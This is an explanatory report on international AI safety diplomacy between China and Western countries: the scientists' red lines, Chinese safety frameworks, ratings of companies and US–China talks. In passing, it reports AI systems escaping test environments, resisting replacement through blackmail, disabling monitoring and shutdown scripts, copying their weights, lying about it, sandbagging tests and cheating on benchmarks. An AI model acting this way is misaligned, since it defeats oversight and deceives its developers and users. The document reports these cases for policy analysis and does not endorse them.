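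On cyberattacks, the fourth subject, the scientists ruled out systems that can independently carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Evaluators can test for this ability by having a model attack a simulated company network. They also now have a real case to examine from July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated the code-sharing site Hugging Face, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Whether the harm was serious enough is debatable, but the limit applies to what a system is able to do, so a model could breach it without causing any loss.

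The last red line is deception. No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other four, so a single false answer would not count. This line protects the others because a model that hides its abilities during a test will pass the test. Researchers can study a model's internal workings or compare its behavior when it seems to detect that it is being watched with its behavior otherwise, but neither method will detect deception that succeeds completely.

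An evaluator could in principle check four of the five red lines before a system's release, because they concern what it can do or enable others to do. The fifth, power seeking, is about the system's actual behavior, which may become clear only in use.

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register large training runs, and an international audit would decide whether each country's rules met a common standard. Countries that failed would lose access to world markets for their AI. The audit would be level four on the scale of convergence, a step that the other side can check. Developers would have to prove their systems were safe, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, so regulators would not need to prove they were dangerous.

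On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. FAR AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though they may just have been polite to their guests. The announcement does not name them.

### Venice: emergencies, proof and verification

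In Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed the institutions needed to enforce red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals. To illustrate them, suppose a developer finds during training that its new model can sometimes copy itself to another server.

Under the first proposal, on emergency preparedness, the developer would report this to a national AI safety authority, with which it had already registered the model. The authority and its foreign counterparts would have agreed on tripwires, which are results that trigger a response decided in advance. If the model then escaped, the authorities would follow a shared contingency plan. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that each country adopted a minimum set of measures.

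The second proposal is a safety assurance framework. A model below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write them. Independent auditors would examine the developer's staff, systems and records, and a government could forbid further training until outside experts approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release because models may behave differently when they interact with other AI systems.

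A foreign government would still have to take the developer's word for all this. The scientists' third proposal was therefore research into verification, funded by governments and philanthropists in many countries. They suggested audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. These might let one state confirm that another had declared its large training runs, without learning how the other's models work.

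Of the three proposals, verification is the furthest from existing practice and probably the most important for relations between China and the United States. It is also the most politically awkward, because American firms design the best chips and Beijing would have reason to suspect that a monitoring device on one of them recorded more than training runs. The scientists asked for international teams to develop verification methods and try to break them, which might reduce the distrust but would take years.

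They also asked states to cooperate on safety and to keep that cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. In practice the two overlap, as the chip example suggests.

### Shanghai: evidence of deception

The first three statements were mainly about future systems. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that "some AI systems" had already shown the ability and tendency to work against their developers' attempts to keep them safe and under control, and gave several examples. Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, noted this change in its *Special Edition* (2025) and took it as a sign of greater urgency.

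A model has the capability to deceive if it can deceive when told to, and the propensity if it tends to do so without instructions. Tests published in the preceding months had found some of both. In December 2024 the British firm Apollo Research gave several models a goal, then let them find information that their developers planned to replace or restrict them. Some tried to switch off the monitoring or to copy what appeared to be their own weights elsewhere, and then denied it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models, placed in a fictional company that was about to replace it, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair.

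Both experiments used invented situations that left the model with few other ways to reach its goal. They show that the behaviour can occur, but give little indication of how often it would in ordinary use. The phrase "some AI systems" is cautious enough to fit this evidence.

The Shanghai statement called for proof from developers that their systems are safe, red lines that countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Most of this was already in the Beijing and Venice statements. The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as they had done in Beijing.

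### London: a one-year warning

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about AI-enabled attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The full text of the joint statement is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal capacity would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities, and they expected biological misuse to follow. They wrote that in two years, frontier models had gone from well below PhD experts to above them at laboratory troubleshooting.

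Their requests are the most practical in the series:

- Governments and developers should agree on thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and write them into a legal agreement.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access, so that they can repair weaknesses before the public gets the model.
- The leading AI countries should each build the capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers, and share information about threats.
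- Companies that make synthetic DNA should have to screen orders for dangerous sequences.
- Developers of open-weight models should look for ways to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

The last request matters because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall it. China's government promotes open-source release abroad, and Wu Zhaohui had defended it at Bletchley. Yao and Zhang therefore signed a text that was more cautious about open-source release than their government usually is.

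The London statement was also narrower than the earlier ones. The signatories no longer asked for a third of research spending, registration of models or an international audit, and they did not use the term "red lines". They mentioned loss of control only as one of the later risks for which the cyber problem should serve as a warning. Demands had become more specific with each meeting, but in London this was partly because the scientists had chosen a problem that governments might act on. Both Washington and Beijing want to stop criminals from shutting down their hospitals, and each can say so without accusing the other.

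The Chinese and English texts again differ slightly. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation.

### What governments have taken up

| The scientists' demand | Closest official text | Accepted by both China and Western governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Chinese texts since 2023, and the Lima accounts | Only for the decision to use nuclear weapons |
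| International safety research | Bletchley Declaration | Yes, in general terms |
| Thresholds for severe risks | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No, China did not sign |
| Mutually recognised tests | China's 2025 Action Plan | No, it commits only China |
| Incident reporting and emergency plans | US-China incident channel of 2026 | Partly, as a line of communication with the United States |
| Registration of powerful models | EU AI Act | No |
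| Shutdown of all copies after a violation | None | No |
| A third of AI research spending on safety | None | No |
| Market access that depends on an international audit | None | No |
| Ways for states to verify each other's claims | None | No |

Governments have mostly accepted the easy demands and not acted on those that would give foreigners power over domestic developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with very large amounts of computing power. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, had a similar rule. Both rules are domestic, so neither gives China any information.

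The Seoul ministers' statement, issued two months after the scientists met in Beijing, is the nearest that governments have come to the red lines, because it has passages on deception and self-copying. At the same summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, 16 companies agreed to set limits on unacceptable risk and to hold back systems they could not make safe enough. The only mainland Chinese company among them was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the red lines in March, which suggests the meeting may have influenced that company. The ministers' statement isn't good evidence that the scientists influenced governments, because Western safety institutes were already working on thresholds.

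Chinese officials tend to share the scientists' aims but not their methods. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and so has a reason to look for Chinese support. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (July 2024), which came four months after the red lines, calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", which are qualities rather than prohibited actions.

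Chinese officials have since used language closer to the scientists'. MIRI quotes Xi as calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control", along with early-warning and emergency systems. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said countries should strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He was responding to warnings from the American AI industry, which are at least as likely as the dialogues to have influenced the official language.

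### Whom the signatories represent

The Chinese signatories are few but well connected. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four people from Chinese institutions among the 19 signatories at Ditchley and about 15 among the 32 in Shanghai, where Chinese institutes were the hosts. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, whose links to the government came up in connection with the policy dialogues, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, also signed in Shanghai. Their signatures may matter more than a famous professor's, since CAICT tests models and helps write technical standards.

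According to the Carnegie Endowment, concern about AI safety in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. By 2025 this concern had spread beyond the people who sign these statements. At the Shanghai conference that July, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that self-improving AI could exceed human control, according to Concordia AI. The head of CAICT warned of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, though the official account doesn't list the risks they discussed.

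Several of the same Chinese scientists appear on other texts, so a count of Chinese signatures across all of them would overstate the number of people involved. Yao, Zeng and Tse signed a 2025 statement on AI and biosecurity, as did Zhang Weiwen, a biosafety specialist at Tianjin University, according to NTI's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*. The signatories warned that AI could help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. Zeng also supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Tse sat on the steering committee for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and someone from Huawei contributed. That document lists research topics, including how to assess the risk of losing control,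 so a company can contribute without accepting any limit on its products.

Chinese companies are the biggest gap among the signatories. People from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun have signed at least one statement, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent is on the first four lists. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are also missing, but the heads of American laboratories often write about extreme risks themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, looked for similar essays by their Chinese counterparts and found none. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI development, and all the signatories AFP named worked for Western companies. However, they addressed the US government, so Chinese engineers had little reason to sign.

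A Chinese executive who stays silent may think the danger is exaggerated, or may prefer to leave such a sensitive subject to the party. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. He also reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", and that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu's chief executive had signed on to a red line against AI improving itself without human approval and assistance. "Fully self-training" leaves little room for human assistance, even if Zhipu's staff approved the training.

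The scientists also disagree on some points. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of slides by Zeng, describes risk prevention as "passive" and favours an active effort to help humans and AI live together. A speaker at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai proposed that 10 per cent of AI research effort should go to safety, less than a third of what the Ditchley and Beijing groups had wanted. In April 2026, China Daily reported, four large Chinese professional associations, including the China Computer Federation, issued a statement that was mainly about the public good and the balance between development and security. That statement is probably closer to average opinion among Chinese computer scientists than anything signed at the dialogues.

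Existential risk from AI is no longer a marginal subject in China. In November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a warning that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower AI development, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

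## Whether safety practice in China matches its statements abroad

The Cyberspace Administration, unlike a party journal, can require Chinese companies to test their models. TC260, the committee that writes its technical standards, would probably design the test. Every September since 2024, TC260 has published a general guide to AI risks called the AI Safety Governance Framework. The guide is voluntary, but it sets out the risks that companies and regulators should worry about, so it is better evidence of official thinking than a speech at a foreign summit. TC260 also writes the guide for foreign readers, issuing each version in English as well as Chinese and presenting the series as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

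### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. Its passage on loss of control was more speculative. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

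TC260 sharpened both warnings in version 2.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. The new version described a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, after which a system might gather resources and copy itself, and it made preventing loss of control one of its principles. TC260 also feared that terrorists could learn about weapons from a model and so get around existing controls on them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, which China was promoting abroad at the time. A summary of their article on Longterm Wiki lists Alibaba and Huawei among the organisations that helped develop the framework, so some large companies contributed to warnings about the kind of product they make.

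When TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, it could point to reported cases of some of these risks. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 cites industry reports and names no company, but the last case resembles what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction go beyond what humans can predict and control.

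The committee is vaguer about what to do. It wants research into common rules for "catastrophic risks", a term close to the one China accepted at Bletchley and has mostly avoided in its own international texts. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority. It lists the export controls of "individual countries", an obvious reference to the United States, among the risks to the supply chain. This is less odd in Chinese than in English because *anquan* means both safety and security, and a chip embargo and a model that deceives its testers can both threaten it.

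### What companies have to do

China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, may require developers to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching a chatbot. The rules exempt research and internal use, where some of the worst frontier accidents may happen. A Chinese developer could therefore have an accident like OpenAI's at Hugging Face before the rules applied to its model.

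Chinese regulators did more about frontier risks in 2026 than in earlier years. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January and gave AI risk monitoring a basis in national law, though it left the details to later rules. In May the Cyberspace Administration, the state planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report, the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers are to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions.

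Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the world's first such standard. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

A mandatory standard that included tests for dangerous behaviour would be China's first detailed binding rule on a frontier risk. It might require developers to show, for example, that an agent stops when told to. But the standard could end up requiring only paperwork, and its drafters have not yet had to choose between keeping a test strict and letting a popular product pass. For now, the detailed duties on Chinese companies mostly concern the content chatbots show the public, while much of the official text on weapons and runaway systems is advice.

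### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test frontier models. China's counterpart, presented at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a network that several existing institutes founded together, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and CAICT, the research body under the industry ministry.

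The China AI Safety and Development Association uses a different name for Chinese audiences, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives both names. The Chinese name puts development before safety, and only the English name suggests a membership body that could speak for China. DigiChina concluded that China wanted the association to join the foreign institutes, whose network had left China out.

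The association is therefore mainly a representative body. It gives foreign institutes a contact in China, brings Chinese safety researchers together and can pass their advice to government. In July 2025 it met foreign visitors at the Shanghai conference. It has no regulatory powers, and it does not appear to have its own testing staff or any agreement for access to unreleased Chinese models. The British institute, by contrast, belongs to a government department, employs its own technical staff and has tested American companies' models before release. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department and has signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

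The British and American institutes cannot forbid a release by themselves either, but their results go straight to officials. The association's members, by contrast, have different employers and sponsors. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called the association's creation a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China but expected substantial challenges at home. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise predicted that leading experts would struggle to turn their ambition into influence.

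A network has some advantages. It could draw on the computing power and staff of several institutes that already work on safety, and if one member lost favour with the government, the others could continue. Chinese institutes already test frontier models, but they publish the results under their own names. In February 2026, for instance, Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance issued a benchmark for frontier risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

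### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments (Concordia AI, 2025). An industry alliance organised by CAICT had drawn up the commitments. The signatories included many of China's best-known developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI. Several of these developers have never signed a statement at the scientists' dialogues.

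The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their work and support research on frontier safety. Western companies had made similar promises at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. But the Seoul signatories also agreed to set limits on risk and withhold any model they could not keep within those limits, which the Chinese commitments do not require. A company could meet the Chinese testing commitment by running a few tests and releasing the model whatever the results.

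Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had also made the stricter promise in Seoul. Each signatory there had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Z.ai had not published one by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Mistral, a French signatory, had not published one either.

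In November 2026 three people from Z.ai and five from Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This gave Z.ai a framework to cite, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. The subject suits Z.ai, which releases its models' weights, but staff who help write a framework don't commit their employer to it. Z.ai would show a change more clearly if it applied the framework to its next model and published its findings before release.

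### The Shanghai framework and its test results

The most detailed Chinese scheme for frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which wrote it with Concordia AI in 2025. The scheme defines red lines, which are thresholds of intolerable risk, and yellow lines, which give early warning. Developers can release a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they have to add safeguards and control who gets the model. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, its release or both.

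The idea came from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The title refers to the diagonal on a chart of capability against safety, which development follows if the two advance equally fast. The paper presents the yellow line as an extension of Western practice, particularly the responsible scaling policies of the American company Anthropic. The scientists' dialogue in Venice had proposed much the same arrangement a few months earlier.

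To judge a risk, the laboratory looks at where a model is deployed, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. A model that knows a lot about viruses is more worrying if anyone can download it than if a hospital runs it on a closed network. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to recent frontier models in seven areas. One was collusion between AI systems, and these were the results in the other six:

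| Risk area | Where the models stood in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green |
| AI research that runs without human control | Green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow possible for most models |

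No model crossed a red line in any of the seven areas. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and it wanted a closer study of how an attacker might use the models.

These areas are close to those that Western developers and safety institutes test, and several match the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. A British evaluator would also recognise most of the experiments, so the report is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists understand the risks in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because the laboratory has no power to stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing a model in the red zone. The models it tested are now old, and its green rating for cyberattacks dates from a year before AI agents were breaking into real systems.

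### How outsiders rate Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most recent broad comparison of Chinese and Western developers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results, press reports and a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The panel included Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, who both signed the first joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The last column comes from the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

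| Company | Overall score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Information sharing | Overall score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- | 2.08 |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ | 1.10 |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D | 1.12 |
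| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D | 0.98 |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- | 1.02 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | Not rated |

The gap between the Chinese companies and the American leaders is clearest in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. All three Chinese companies got an F. Their overall scores also fell since December, and DeepSeek lost more than half its points. On current harms, which includes performance on standard safety tests, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. On preparing for extreme risks from future systems, which the table doesn't show, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

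The index is not entirely fair to Chinese companies. It relies on what companies publish, and Chinese developers may report to regulators what American developers put on their websites. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the graders an explanation of Chinese rules, but some indicators still count participation in an EU code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. Another counts support for a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. None of this explains an F in risk assessment, since any company can test whether its model would help someone build weapons and publish the results.

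The graders considered Z.ai more open than Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it was the only one of the three to answer the questionnaire. But they thought all three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. They described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". The government's guidance on those risks is mostly advisory, so a company can defer to it without doing very much.

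SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of those models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. DeepSeek, for instance, released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety tests for it in the journal *Nature* that September.

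The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models it counted. The percentage makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because the count probably includes many small variants of the same system, and few companies anywhere published such results in 2021. The companies may also have run tests privately. Still, very few models had safety results available at launch, which a hospital or a foreign government could use to decide whether to use a model.

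Tests on the models themselves give more mixed results. In December 2026 the American start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were among the worst for cheating, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's best model cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and two of Anthropic's in 4.1 per cent, but xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. An open model from the American chip company Nvidia was the most easily hijacked by hidden instructions, failing 94.3 per cent of the time. Open release seems to explain some of the weakness that people attribute to Chinese developers.

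The British AI Security Institute found a more alarming problem in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of its test environment. American models had done similar things that summer. Chinese developers can therefore no longer argue that their models are too weak to need such tests. A flaw like this in an open-weight model also reaches users whom neither the developer nor the Chinese government can supervise.

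### Western governments and companies also fall short

American developers publish more than Chinese ones, but they have been abandoning their most demanding promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. All four had signed the Seoul commitments and published their frameworks, while Z.ai never published the one it had promised.

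Governments have a similar record. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries promised to develop risk-based policies, but three years later Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills at the start of December 2026, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model. By then the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Europe has the strictest law, yet Mistral, its leading developer, came last in the index.

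American conduct goes beyond American declarations in one respect. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used its powers over exports to do this, although the US government rejects global governance of AI. China has no comparable public case of a regulator withdrawing a frontier model because of its capabilities. In both countries, signatures on international texts are a poor guide to conduct.

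### Beijing rejects the call to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

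State media were harsher. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes China Daily describing the American appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance and Global Times accusing Amodei of a "Cold War playbook". China Daily compared the companies' plan to a club that had written its membership rules before deciding whom to invite.

Beijing had some reason to take offence. Amodei had combined his appeal with a request for continued restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the FBI and two other American agencies had just accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale.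 Amodei also wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but a government would be unlikely to accept a slowdown proposed alongside export restrictions against it.

Guo's reply was narrower than the headlines suggested, as he did not say that AI was safe or that China would never slow down. On the day he dismissed fear-mongering, TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI, a worry close to Amodei's. A day later, Guo cited the new framework and said that China took the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously. He also insisted that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

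No Chinese official is known to have supported a slowdown, and TC260 had just ranked innovation first. Beijing's position was close to that of Donald Trump, who had played down appeals for one the day before Guo spoke and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and prefer standards and state oversight. They have not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies. Tse thinks experts in both countries largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

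### Four explanations for China's engagement

Observers have suggested several motives for China taking part in international AI safety efforts. Each implies how China would behave at home, where foreign audiences matter less.

If **concern about the risks** is the main motive, Chinese authorities should be willing to make sacrifices at home that bring no diplomatic reward. They should warn their own developers as strongly as they warn foreigners, pay for tests and eventually delay products. Their warnings are consistent with this motive. TC260 has written about biological weapons since 2024, although China left them out of its chair's statement in Shanghai in 2026. Beijing has been more candid on this subject with its own companies than with the world, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a show for foreigners. The new work on agents is also consistent with concern about the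 risks. At the start of September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

China's concern about frontier AI seems real and has grown since early 2026, but so far it has placed little burden on Chinese companies. Regulators have not required tests for dangerous capabilities, restricted open-weight releases or made companies publish results. Much of the recent concern is also about foreign models. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. That worry is sincere, but it gives Beijing more reason to strengthen its defences and catch up than to restrain its own developers.

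A government that mainly wanted standing among developing countries would praise the UN, offer training and cheap technology, keep its models open, and keep safety rules at home light enough not to interfere with any of this. Much of China's record fits this description. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, China proposed an open-source AI community for the group, according to The Tribune's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns*. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 calls WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, an authoritative and open platform for cooperation on safety. China has also not imposed a strict limit on model downloads, which would damage its policy of openness.

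This motive explains the speeches better than the technical work. Few governments in Africa or Latin America have asked China to study whether a model resists being shut down. The association of safety institutes also aimed its Paris debut at foreign safety institutes, which are mostly Western.

Export controls strongly affect what China says in meetings with Americans, but the hope of relief from them explains little about its domestic safety rules. Chinese officials raise chips in almost every conversation, and the standards committee TC260 lists export controls among the risks of AI. If China were pursuing safety to win relief, it would hold back costly measures until Washington offered something in return, and would cut its safety work whenever the controls tightened. TC260 instead published its frameworks in 2024, 2025 and 2026 through several rounds of new restrictions, and there is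 no public sign that Beijing has offered a particular safety measure in exchange for chips. If Beijing wanted to persuade Washington that Chinese companies could be trusted with better hardware, it could also have pressed them to publish more than the nine sets of safety results they released by launch day.

If the last motive, **learning from others**, is at work, we would expect Chinese institutes to attend foreign meetings, adopt useful methods and pay close attention to foreign accidents. They have done all three. The Shanghai yellow line builds on Anthropic's policy, the association responds to foreign institutes, and TC260 draws on industry reports of models that misbehaved. This motive might also lead China to take more than it gives, but the evidence that it does so is weak. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its results in English, and Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to investigate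 the attack it suffered because the more restricted American models were less useful for this.

Chinese institutes and standards committees have done most of the learning from Western AI safety practice. Chinese developers have been slower to adopt Western habits such as publishing test results with a new model. A company may see little to gain from publishing them when its regulator doesn't require it and its competitors don't do it.

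These motives can coexist because different Chinese bodies do different parts of the work. The foreign ministry stands to gain the most from the goodwill of developing countries, and the commerce ministry stands to gain the most from better access to chips. Institutes want foreign methods and contacts, while the Cyberspace Administration would share the blame for a disaster at home. The mandatory standard for agents should give outsiders a better way to judge the Cyberspace Administration's influence. If regulators use the standard to delay the release of a profitable Chinese model, concern about the risks would be by far the simplest explanation.

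## The United States and China return to AI talks, 2025 to December 2026

Donald Trump took office again on 20 January 2025, and the AI talks that had begun in Geneva did not resume that year. Trump and Xi Jinping held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House then published a long list of each side's promises, reproduced in Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China would suspend its newest export controls on rare earths, buy American soybeans and end its investigations of American semiconductor companies. The United States would cut tariffs and postpone a rule extending its export restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their affiliates. The list did not include talks on AI.

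The Busan truce still gave the two trade teams, which would take up AI in 2026, a reason to keep meeting. But it ran for only one year, so anything attached to it depended on repeated extensions.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that Xi wanted to prolong the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Accounts differ on what the presidents agreed about AI. China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to set up a government dialogue, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they had discussed the idea without formalising it. Both accounts can be true, since the presidents could have agreed to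 hold talks without settling the participants or agenda.

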